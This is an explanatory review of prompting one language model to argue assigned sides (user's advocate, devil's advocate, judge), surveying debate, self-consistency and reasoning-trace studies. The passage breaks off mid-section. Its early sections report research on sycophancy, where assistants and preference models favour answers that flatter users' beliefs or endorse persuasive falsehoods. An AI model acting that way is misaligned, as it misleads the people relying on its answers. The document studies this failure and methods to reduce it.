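# Assigned viewpoints inside one AI agent, and whether they make its reasoning more robust

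## What it means for one model to argue with itself

Assigning viewpoints is a prompting method in which a developer instructs one language model to argue several sides of a question, including the user's, and then give a single answer. Developers hope that considering opposing arguments will make the answer correct more often and less influenced by what the user wanted to hear.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. The weights then stay fixed, and the model's only other source of information is the prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and perhaps some documents. The model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on the text so far, including the model's own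 output, up to a limit called the context window. Developers further train a reasoning model to write a long working-out, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. An argument that the model writes early on, for whichever side, therefore becomes part of the input to what it writes afterwards.

Suppose a user has found a nine-year-old car for €6,000, thinks the seller seems honest, and asks the model whether their plan to skip the mechanic's inspection is fine. The model's draft answer is that the user should pay for the inspection. A *voice* is a viewpoint that the developer has told the model to speak for while it deliberates. The *user's advocate* is the voice that makes the best case for what the user believes, wants or has done. Here, it argues that the service book is complete, the price leaves room for a repair, and another buyer is coming tonight. The *devil's advocate* argues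 against the current answer, whatever its merits. Since the draft recommends the inspection, the devil's advocate also argues for skipping it, perhaps because a quick look misses the expensive faults anyway. If the draft had approved of the plan, the devil's advocate would have argued against the plan, and the two advocates would have been on opposite sides. The *judge* is the call to the model, or the passage of its text, that reads the arguments and decides the final answer, which might be to get the inspection and offer the seller a small deposit to hold the car until tomorrow.

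### Sycophancy and where it comes from

The user with the car has already hinted at the answer they want, and language models are known to be swayed by such hints. Sycophancy means changing an answer to suit the user's stated opinion without a reason that bears on the question. It is sensible for the model to soften its advice if the user adds that a mechanic checked the car last week, but sycophantic if the user adds only "I really do think it's fine."

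The usual explanation for an assistant's tendency to agree with people is its training. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They train a second model, the preference model, on those choices to score new replies roughly as people would. Then they adjust the assistant until its replies score highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

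Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that leaning in 15,000 pairs of replies from preference data that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They had the model GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a regression to predict which reply the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour, and no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, on 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions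 it lost to the persuasive falsehood 45% of the time.

Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in the model before training on ratings began, so earlier stages of training must also contribute.

When they gave people the same choice, the raters did not hold the misconception themselves, so no reply flattered them. The raters also couldn't look anything up, and they chose the truth less reliably as the topics got harder. A well-made case for a false belief could mislead them even without flattery. This matters to anyone who plans to build a user's advocate, because the advocate deliberately produces well-made cases for the user's beliefs, which a judge then has to read.

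### Three outcomes that come apart

Whether arguing "works" depends on what it is meant to do. It could do at least three things, and an agent can manage one while failing at the others.

An answer is robust if it is correct and stays correct when someone rephrases the question, asks it again or pushes back. Stability alone isn't enough, because a model that gives the same wrong date every time is also stable.

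Independence from the user is different from accuracy. A model can become more accurate on neutrally worded questions and still give way as readily as before when the user states a view. A model that ignores the user's opinion altogether is independent, but it may be wrong just as often, and it will ignore helpful hints as well as misleading ones. Contradicting the user does not count as independence, because the answer still depends on what the user thinks.

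Arguing with itself can also entrench a model's errors. Entrenchment happens when an early error survives the exchange and ends up with more apparent support than it had at first. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the argument then fixes 12 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 7 of the 70 right ones. The score rises to 75, but 18 of the original errors remain, each now backed by a written debate. A reader who sees only the final answers and their supporting arguments may be less able to catch those 18 errors than before, and the accuracy score doesn't measure this effect.

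### Real dissent and assigned dissent

The case for argument as an aid to thinking rests largely on research with people. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their attempts at persuasion, and that seeking the truth alone is a side use. On this theory, people are biased when they produce arguments, because they look for support for their own side, but fairly demanding when they evaluate someone else's. People who disagree can therefore divide the work when they argue, with each making the case for their own view and testing the other's.

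Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to test it. About 10% of people get it right alone, but in some experiments groups reached 80%. Mercier and Sperber cite transcripts in which most participants gave up their first answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong, which suggests that they weren't just conforming. Some groups even found the solution when no member had started with it.

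The strong results for groups are limited to problems with a demonstrably correct answer, and groups' record on other kinds of task is very mixed. The members also have to disagree. Human groups become entrenched when everyone already holds the same view, because each member adds arguments for it, nobody checks them, and the group ends up more convinced.

When nobody in a group disagrees, the group can appoint someone to do so. The Catholic Church did this in 1587, when it gave a devil's advocate the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works, and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, people in groups of four considered a personal injury case from behind partitions, communicating by computer. All of them favoured low compensation. The messages they saw were scripted.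 In some groups, one supposed member used the same words to argue for a high award, whether as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. When participants later listed their thoughts, those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. The experiment compared an appointed advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it does not establish that an appointed advocate is worse than none.

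In the other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every dissent condition. She was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be exactly what she argued. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent produced more and better solutions. Even the advocate known to believe her own case did not produce this benefit, although she differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that listeners treat a role-player differently because there is no point in trying to change a role-player's mind.

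Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that favoured their preferred option. All these experiments measured thoughts, proposals and searches, not whether people reached a correct answer. The wider literature is also less one-sided than Nemeth's results. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research on devil's advocates mixed, with some evidence that they help.

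### Arguing with oneself

The nearest human parallel to a model with several voices is a person who makes a guess, argues against it and guesses again. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then simply estimated again. The other half had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's two estimates.

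Averaging a first guess with a worse second guess can still reduce the error if the two miss in opposite directions. If the first guess misses the truth by *e* and the second misses by *k* times *e* on the other side, the average misses by *e*·|1 − *k*|/2, which is smaller than *e* whenever *k* is below 3. For example, if the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 80, the average is 95, closer than either. When both guesses fall on the same side, averaging improves on the first guess only if the second is closer to the truth.

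Averaging a first guess with a plain second guess improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The gain was 4.1 points with the self-critical guess and 7.1 points with another student's guess. Arguing with oneself seemed to give a little over half the benefit of asking someone else, although 12 of the 50 students who did it became less accurate.

A later analysis cast doubt on that result. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis noticed that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, while the self-critical group almost never did. A repeated answer counts as zero gain, and because the original analysis took each student's median gain, the zeros lowered the plain group's result. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years.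 Herzog and Hertwig replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013). They defended their measure by arguing that reluctance to change one's mind is a real psychological fact that belongs in the analysis, but conceded that the advantage of self-criticism depends on the measure. That concession is serious for a builder because it leaves open whether arguing with oneself helps any more than being asked twice.

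More recent work suggests that arguing with yourself helps on hard questions but not on easy ones. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, ran three experiments with 2,884 people in all. Some made an ordinary second guess. Others answered again as a friend whose opinions differ sharply from their own, which is very close to what a developer asks of a voice. Taking the friend's view lowered the correlation between first and second guesses from about 0.75 to 0.33, but in two of the three experiments it brought no reliable overall gain over an ordinary second guess. In the two larger experiments, the friend's view did better than an ordinary second guess on 20 and 22 of the 30 hardest questions, but on only 11 and 9 of the 30 easiest.

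Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic explains this. If the truth is 50%, a guess of 53% is easily made worse by averaging it with a distant second opinion. A friend's 30%, for example, brings the average to 41.5%. But someone who guesses 80% gains from averaging with any lower percentage. In practice, people seldom know beforehand which kind of question they are facing.

### One set of weights

The analogy with a group of people fails because a model's voices all run on the same weights. If the weights hold a wrong date for a treaty, both advocates and the judge start from that date, and debate will not correct it unless something else in the model's knowledge or the prompt conflicts with it. Assigned voices can still bring up facts that the model knew but had not used, much as the Basel students could. Unlike the fellow student, they cannot bring in different knowledge with different errors.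 Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, similarly complains that experiments on debate between separate models mostly use similar models and encourage them to cooperate, which removes the diversity that Mercier and Sperber's theory requires. Pecher reports gains from debate when the models differ enough, but a single model under several instructions is far from meeting that condition.

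A single model has no sincere dissenter, because each voice argues the side a developer assigned it. It is uncertain whether this does the same harm as in Nemeth's groups, because her explanation depends on listeners knowing that the speaker is acting, and a developer can keep that information from the judge. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that people argue weakly for positions they do not hold and that colleagues come to dislike them for constant opposition. At least the second problem does not apply to a voice in a model, since it has no colleagues.

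The dispute over the Basel data applies almost unchanged to a model arguing with itself. The model's equivalent of guessing again is self-consistency, which means asking it the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer. If a developer finds that three voices and a judge beat a single answer, that does not yet show that the opposition helped, because several independent attempts might have done as well.

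Averaging, however, helps with numerical estimates but mostly not with recommendations. When two guesses at a date fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging them cancels errors even if nobody knows which guess was better. But "get the inspection" and "skip it" have no midpoint, so the judge has to choose between them or write something new. A disagreement between the voices therefore improves the answer only if the judge can tell which argument is better.

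## Setting up the voices in one prompt or in separate calls

A developer has to decide how the model will write the arguments that a judge later chooses between. In *single-script deliberation*, the model writes all the voices in one continuous text, so it has all the earlier text as input when it writes each voice. In *separate-call debate*, the developer's program calls the model once for each voice, and a call includes the other voices' words only if the program passes them on.

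### All the voices in one script

Single-script deliberation needs only one prompt. For the user with the used car, a developer could write something like this and fill in the parts in curly brackets:

```
Question: {question}
Facts and documents: {background}
The user's view: {what the user believes, wants or has done}

Write out each of these steps in order.
1. Draft. Answer the question and give your main reasons.
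2. User's advocate. Make the best case for the user's view,
   without inventing facts.
3. Devil's advocate. Make the best case against the draft.
4. Judge. For each argument, say whether it is true and
   whether it matters to the question.
5. Final answer. Keep the draft or change it, and name the
   argument that decided the matter.
Do not stop before step 5.
```

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) described an early version, Solo Performance Prompting, in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. Its voices are personas, meaning characters or kinds of expert that the model plays, and they mostly cooperate. The prompt contains a general instruction, two worked examples and the task. In one test, the model had to write a story that mentioned the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album. It went through these steps:

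1. **Naming personas.** The model lists the participants it thinks the task needs. One is always a leader called "AI Assistant", and here another was a Jay Chou fan.
2. **Brainstorming.** Each participant offers what it knows. The fan supplies the song's title.
3. **Drafting.** The leader writes a first version.
4. **Criticism.** The other participants comment on it. The fan checks that the right song is in the story.
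5. **Revision.** The leader rewrites the draft, and the criticism continues until every participant is satisfied.

A persona can also represent the audience. In one worked example, the model is writing a poem for a ten-year-old child, and the child is one of the personas. This is the closest the method comes to a user's advocate, although the child represents what a reader needs rather than what a user believes.

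Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 with three kinds of task. In the first, the model had to write a story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and the score was the share of correct answers in the story. The second was based on the game Codenames. The model gave a one-word hint for some target words, then had to use the hint to pick them out of a longer list. The third used 200 logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The comparison included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer.

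| Task | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Solo Performance Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 74.6% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 77.0% | 68.5% | 84.7% |
| Codenames | 75.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.3% |

Compared with a plain prompt, the personas helped most on the logic puzzles, but chain-of-thought produced most of the same gain, solving only about five fewer puzzles out of 200. On trivia, the personas raised scores by 5.3 and 7.7 points while chain-of-thought lowered them, which fits the idea that a voice can bring up facts the model had learned but not used. Wang and colleagues did not test self-consistency, which might have done as well as the personas.

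They also tried a fixed pair of personas, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", which did worse on every task than personas the model chose for itself. In one example, a "Film Expert" gave the right answer where the plain "Expert" failed. But with the fixed pair, the model sometimes stopped before giving a final answer, as if waiting for someone else to reply, so unfinished runs may explain part of the gap. Writing a detailed profile of each persona brought no further gain.

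The method did not help GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama2-13b-chat, two weaker models. Llama2 often named the participants and then stopped, which is why the skeleton above ends with an instruction to reach step 5. In 2023, Wang and colleagues concluded that only models at GPT-4's level could benefit, but much smaller models can now at least finish the script. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) includes a retest on programming problems with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model. Solo Performance Prompting solved 84.7%, chain-of-thought 83.5% and self-consistency with five samples 83.7%. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so these differences amount to one or two problems. Solo Performance Prompting averaged 32 seconds per problem, against 2.6 for chain-of-thought.

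In *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had personas debate instead of cooperate. The developer sets the number of personas, and the model chooses them, writes three rounds of arguments and rebuttals, and ends with a vote, without a judge. On 200 grid puzzles, using five personas raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of solved puzzles from 28.9% to 37.0% and GPT-4o's from 22.3% to 24%. GPT-4o mini's share fell from 18.5% to 14%, and Sandwar and colleagues report that its debates often wandered off topic or repeated the same wrong ideas.

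Chain-of-thought with one worked example was the only baseline. GPT-4o also filled in more individual cells correctly with the debate, 49% against 36%, but its blank answers fell from 22.3% to 0.8%, so much of that gain may come from finishing the answer in a readable form. Sandwar and colleagues tried between 2 and 15 personas in more than 30 evaluations, and five did best on the grids but seven on multiple-choice versions. With that many settings tried, luck probably contributed to the best results. The vote is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every persona has read all the others before voting.

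Sun and Zeng (2025), in *Introspection of Thought Helps AI Agents*, wrote the whole procedure as pseudo-code, a mixture of Python and English that the model follows line by line. Two debaters each work out an answer. In every round they present their arguments, criticise each other, respond to the criticism and adjust their answers, until they agree. With DeepSeek-V2.5, this averaged 81.3 points across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering, compared with 74.7 for a plain prompt and 76.4 for the best alternative, which explores several branches of reasoning. Sun and Zeng report that their method also used 58.3% fewer tokens than that alternative. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token.

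The experiment had no separate-call debate as a baseline, so it cannot show that a debate in one script is as good as one in several calls. Developers also should not copy the pseudo-code as written. Its loop continues while the debaters disagree *or* have completed fewer than ten rounds, so the debate lasts ten rounds even if they agree sooner, and it may never end if they don't agree. The condition should say *and*, and the code needs a rule for choosing an answer if the debaters still disagree after ten rounds. The last line asks for the result without an explanation. A model that follows this instruction may write no debate, in which case the improvement came from something other than voices reading each other's arguments. The prompt should ask for written arguments if they are supposed to affect the answer.

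### A separate call for each voice

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a compact set of prompts for separate-call debate. One call answers the question. An affirmative voice receives that answer and gives reasons for it, a negative voice has to disagree and offer its own answer, and a judge reads both. With a user's advocate added, the skeleton could look like this:

```
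CALL 1: DRAFT
Receives: question, background
"Answer the question and give your main reasons."

CALL 2: USER'S ADVOCATE
Receives: question, background, the user's view
"Make the best case for this view, without inventing facts."

CALL 3: DEVIL'S ADVOCATE
Receives: question, background, draft
"Make the best case against this answer, without inventing facts."

OPTIONAL EXCHANGE
Run calls 2 and 3 again, adding the other's argument to each.
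"Answer the strongest point here, or concede it."

CALL 4: JUDGE
Receives: question, background, draft, all arguments
"Decide which arguments are true and matter to the question.
Then give the final answer and the reason for it."
```

The draft needs to include its reasons because both advocates may oppose it. They do in the car example, where nobody else argues for the inspection.

The simplest separate-call debate assigns no viewpoints. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran three copies of GPT-3.5. Each copy answered the question alone, then received the other two answers and was asked to use them as additional information to update its own. The program can repeat this step, and the copies usually end up agreeing.

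On 100 grade-school maths problems, a single answer was right 77% of the time, a majority vote among the copies 81% and the debate 85%. With error margins of about four points, the debate's lead over voting is uncertain. The lead was clearer on arithmetic, where the vote reached 69% and the debate 82%. The debate also used more calls than the vote, so the comparison is unequal. But sometimes all the copies started out wrong and the debate still reached the right answer, which a vote on their first answers could not have done. In other cases, the copies confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

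Du and colleagues found that the copies agreed with each other fairly readily. When they changed the prompt wording so that each copy kept its own answer longer, the debates took more rounds but ended with better answers.

These scores are dated. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open models on 100 problems from the same maths benchmark. The models averaged 87.9% with a single answer, which is higher than GPT-3.5 scored with the debate.

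### Opposed roles and the problem of getting stuck

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) gave the voices opposite sides. The affirmative voice answers first. The negative voice then receives that answer and an instruction to disagree, give reasons and propose its own answer. After each round, a judge decides whether the correct answer has emerged. If it hasn't, the voices continue for up to three rounds, and then the judge must take an answer from the transcript.

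One of their questions is how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The affirmative voice gave the obvious answer of three, which is the ratio of the two circumferences. The negative voice pointed out that travelling around the larger circle adds one more turn, and the judge correctly chose four.

On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26% with a plain prompt, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37% with the debate. GPT-4 scored 51% without debate, so switching to the stronger model helped more than adding debate to the weaker one.

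Liang and colleagues designed the opposed roles to solve what they call *degeneration of thought*. They argue that once a model has become confident in an answer, it cannot produce new ideas by reflecting alone, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest this happens because the model's biases shape its reflection as well as its answer, it resists changing its answer, and it receives no outside feedback. As evidence, they had models either reflect or debate for five rounds, and marked by hand whether each answer disagreed with the one before. When models reflected alone, their answers seldom disagreed with the previous ones.

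The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The negative voice was instructed to disagree, so its disagreement doesn't show that it produced a new idea. The improvement on trick questions is better evidence.

Other experiments from 2023 found almost the opposite problem. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its own Codenames answers, its score fell from 75.2% to 64.6% because it tended to change good answers. Du and colleagues found that reflection lowered GPT-3.5's score on exam questions from 63.9% to 57.7%, so it can't have simply kept its first answers.

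*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also counts against a general claim that models get stuck when they reflect alone. It compares three rounds of revision in isolation with three rounds of debate among copies of the same model. On a set of hard exam questions, three models scored 66.7%, 65.3% and 47.7% when they revised in isolation, but 60.7%, 62.0% and 45.0% when they debated. Isolated revision also used less than half as many tokens. The debates were unguided, so the comparison does not directly test Liang and colleagues' opposed roles, but it does show that a model can improve its answers without hearing from another voice.

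Left to themselves, some models keep bad answers and others abandon good ones, and the wording of the prompt probably affects which happens. A builder therefore shouldn't assume that a model will stick to its first answer. Opposed roles are useful mainly because they guarantee that the judge will read a case against the draft.

### Who reads whom

Using separate calls does not in itself make the voices independent, as a short proof in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* shows. The proof compares separate calls that each receive the full history so far with a single continuing conversation that gives the model the same history and instructions at each step. If the model also generates text in the same way and any tools it uses behave predictably, both arrangements are equally likely to produce any particular transcript. Separate calls therefore make a difference only when the developer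 leaves some of this context out.

The second skeleton keeps the user's view out of the draft call and the draft out of the user's advocate's call. In the single script, the user's view is in the context from the start, and the user's advocate's case is in the context when the model writes the devil's advocate's part. If the draft contains a wrong date, that date is also in the context for every later voice.

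Published methods differ in how many voices answer independently at first. In Du and colleagues' method, three copies of the model each write a first answer without seeing the others'. In Liang and colleagues' debate, only the affirmative voice answers independently, because the negative voice responds to the affirmative's answer. In a single script, only the first voice to speak can be independent of the others.

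Independent first answers can also reveal uncertainty. Du and colleagues noticed that the copies tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain, although each copy's stated confidence was high when asked directly. A developer can therefore treat disagreement in the first round as a warning, whatever answer the debate later produces. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the copies share weights and can all make the same mistake.

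### What each arrangement costs

Separate calls cost more mainly because the model has to read the same material repeatedly. Suppose the question and background take up 2,000 tokens and each voice writes 300. Ignoring the instructions and the short statement of the user's view, the model reads 2,000 tokens for the single script. In the second skeleton without the optional exchange, it reads 2,000 each for the draft and the user's advocate, 2,300 for the devil's advocate and 2,900 for the judge, a total of 9,200. It writes about 1,200 tokens in both arrangements. The separate calls need not take much longer, though, because the draft and the user's advocate can run at the same time.

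Ferreira and colleagues measured the effect of this rereading. Three copies debating for three rounds produced about as much text as nine independent answers, but used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long.

A developer can avoid some of this cost by keeping one conversation and adding each voice's instruction at the end. The model can then reuse stored calculations for text it has already processed (the key-value cache). *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* compares this with separate calls for procedures that divide a task among several roles. On one set of questions that required combining facts, separate calls cost $1.44 and one conversation cost an estimated $0.53, assuming ideal reuse, but the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4. On Qwen-3 8B, where the measurements were direct, the same method took almost as long in one conversation, 53.5 seconds against 55.0, and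 its score on programming problems rose from 86.8% to 90.5%. The roles in these tests cooperated, so the results are a better guide to cost than to the quality of a debate. A drawback of the shared conversation is that every voice has access to everything in it.

Long debates can also fail without any obvious error. If the transcript fills the context window, the model has no room to reply and returns an empty answer, which a scoring program counts as wrong. Ferreira and colleagues found this with five models that write long reasoning traces. One scored 24% on a set of difficult science questions with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. The researchers recommend a window at least as large as the number of voices times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn. Three voices writing up to 10,000 tokens each in each of three rounds would need 90,000, plus room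 for the question and background. Single scripts can also run out of room, because developers and providers limit how much a model may write in one reply.

### Choosing the number and kind of voices

The evidence on how many voices to use is mixed. Arithmetic scores rose as Du and colleagues added copies. But human ratings fell from 3.69 to 3.58 and then 3.49 out of 5 when Liang and colleagues increased the number of debaters in a translation task from two to three and then four. As the text grew, the debaters forgot each other's points and the judge found it harder to extract an answer. Models now handle long texts much better, but adding voices can still lower accuracy. *MADIAVE* (2025), a debate system for inferring attributes that a description doesn't state, reports lower accuracy with three to five agents than with two when the total number of calls stays at ten.

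More rounds seem to add little. When Ferreira and colleagues tested mixed teams of models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the models saw each other's answers once, then stayed level through five rounds. Liang and colleagues got worse translations when they forced a debate to continue after the judge would have stopped it.

A sensible starting point is therefore a draft, two advocates and a judge, with at most one exchange. Another voice is worth adding only if it would raise points the others would miss. For example, if the car's buyer shares it with a partner who drives the children to school, a voice for the partner might bring up safety.

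Giving the voices colourful personas is riskier. Ferreira and colleagues gave small models personas such as a "Zen master communicating in koans" and compared them with debaters who had no persona. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on maths problems and 7.3 points on commonsense questions. Accuracy fell less when the personas differed more from one another, and when the models were more capable.

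The personas in Solo Performance Prompting had a different purpose, which may be why its gains appear to conflict with this result. GPT-4 chose its own personas to suit each question, such as a film expert for a question about a film. Ferreira and colleagues chose theirs for how similar or different they were, without regard to the task. Du and colleagues' result falls between the two. With a professor, a doctor and a mathematician as debaters, exam scores rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, or about three questions in a sample of 100. It seems safest to define a voice by the case it has to make or the knowledge it should supply, and to leave out its personality.

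The strength of the opposition also matters. Liang and colleagues tried four instructions, from requiring full agreement to forbidding any. By default, they told the debaters that full agreement wasn't necessary because the aim was to find the correct answer. This worked better than making the debaters disagree on every point. They suspect that forced disagreement turned the debate into a contest to win. A devil's advocate should have to make the best case against the draft without having to deny points that are plainly true.

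Finally, the model has to be capable of playing the roles. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) put one model into all three of Liang and colleagues' roles and compared the debate's score with the model's score alone. On 437 questions about photographs of real-world scenes, the model Pixtral scored 70.25% alone and 62.24% in the debate, a loss of about 35 questions. On 190 visual maths problems, it went from 32.10% to 31.05%, a loss of only two problems. Working alone, Claude 3.5 scored slightly lower than Pixtral on the maths problems, but it gained about eight points from the same debate, so a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how well it will debate.

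Zhang and colleagues assigned roles by holding an audition before each debate. Three models each wrote a sample contribution for every role, and all three scored the samples from 1 to 5 on criteria for that role. The model with the highest average got the role. In one audition for the negative role, a model agreed with the affirmative's wrong answer and scored 2, while another found the mistake and scored 5. On 448 graduate-level science questions, debates with roles assigned this way got 59.15% right, compared with 54.24% when the best single model played every role. Some of that gain may have come from picking models that already had the right answer, because the criteria rewarded correctness as well as suitability for the role.

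A developer with only one model can't give a role to a different model, but can still test how well the model plays each role. They can run each voice on a few dozen questions with known answers, check whether it argues its assigned side, and compare the judge's final answers with those the model gives alone. If the debate does worse, as it did with Pixtral, they should change the roles or drop the debate.

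## Deciding whether a reasoning model needs assigned voices

Many of the debates described so far used models that write little before they answer. A reasoning model first writes a long trace, which often contains unprompted objections, second attempts and corrections. If the trace already contains objections to the model's first answer, an assigned devil's advocate may only repeat them, at extra cost to the developer.

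### Arguments inside the trace

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models do better than other models partly because their traces simulate a conversation among people with different views, which they call a *society of thought*. They collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. For comparison, they gave the same problems to ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which have the same base models as R1 and QwQ.

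Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as the rater and counted four behaviours in each trace:

- **Question and answer:** the model poses a question and later answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict:** it disagrees with something it wrote earlier, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** it combines the conflicting ideas.

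Kim and colleagues compared traces on the same problem and adjusted for length. Repeated questions and answers were 35 percentage points more common in R1's traces than in V3's, perspective shifts 21 points and reconciliation 19 points. For the same three behaviors, the differences between QwQ and its counterpart were 46, 38 and 34 points. Conflict, the behavior closest to what a devil's advocate does, was 29 points more common in QwQ's traces, but Kim and colleagues list no such difference for R1.

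R1 also wrote more of this back-and-forth on harder problems, such as graduate-level science questions, and very little on simple logic problems. In Van de Calseyde and Efendić's experiments, people benefited from imagining a friend who disagreed with them mainly on hard questions. A reasoning model may therefore already produce opposing views on the problems where they help most.

Kim and colleagues then had the rater count the perspectives in each trace, fill in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, and attribute every word to one of them. On a chemistry problem, the rater found five perspectives in R1's trace, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions, and one in V3's.

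In a check on transcripts of 1,196 human debates, with the speakers' names removed and the text run together, the rater attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. It can therefore separate real speakers fairly well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't measure how often the rater would find several people in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind. That mistake is the concern here, because a single careful person also asks questions, changes approach and writes "Wait, that can't be right".

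### Steering and training experiments

Counting behaviours can't show that they improve answers, so Kim and colleagues also tried to change the behaviours. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into thousands of components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from R1, Kim and colleagues picked a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" used in conversation to express surprise or realisation.

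They then steered the model by amplifying this feature while it wrote. Steering replaces the model's activations at some point, *h*, with *h* + *s*·*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *s* is the strength. They tested this on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles in which the model has to reach a target from given numbers. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Steering the feature at a strength of 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it at a strength of −10 lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Kim and colleagues dropped strengths of 15 and −15 because steering that strongly lowered accuracy.

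The gain is large, and because Kim and colleagues intervened on the feature, it is better evidence of a cause than the counts are. It is less clear what the feature did. Steering added nearly six checks of a result against the target per trace, but less than one case of abandoning an approach. Trying a combination, noticing that it misses and trying another works well on these puzzles, so the benefit may have come from more frequent checking rather than a second viewpoint. When Kim and colleagues steered randomly chosen features, those linked to conversation raised accuracy only about four points more than the others, so most of the 28-point gain probably comes from something particular to the "Oh!" feature.

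Researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct puzzle answers in the right format. Over 250 steps its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to write more questions and conflicts, although the reward did not depend on them. The researchers also first trained two copies of the model on 500 worked examples, then applied the same rewards. One copy's examples were dialogues among two to four personas, and the other's were monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue copy reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue copy 28%.

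A similar-sized Llama model showed a wider gap, 40% against 18% after 150 steps. Kim and colleagues treat this gap as lasting in their main text, but they write in a figure caption that the two versions eventually converge. It is safer to conclude only that dialogue examples help a small model learn faster.

None of these experiments gave a finished reasoning model a prompt with assigned roles. In VentureBeat's *AI models that simulate internal debate dramatically improve accuracy*, James Evans, a co-author of the study, nevertheless advises developers to give prompted voices opposing dispositions that make debate inevitable. The advice may be good, but the results could equally support assigning no roles. If training for correct answers already produces useful conflict, a reasoning model has it without being prompted to play roles.

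### Testing the idea of inner voices

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for personas directly in a model's activations. Their eight personas represent stages of problem-solving, such as an Interpreter who reads the question, an Explorer who tries ideas, a Verifier who checks them and an Arbiter who commits to an answer. To find the Planner, for instance, they told a model to respond like a strategic planner, then told it not to plan, and subtracted the second set of average activations from the first to get a direction that represents planning.

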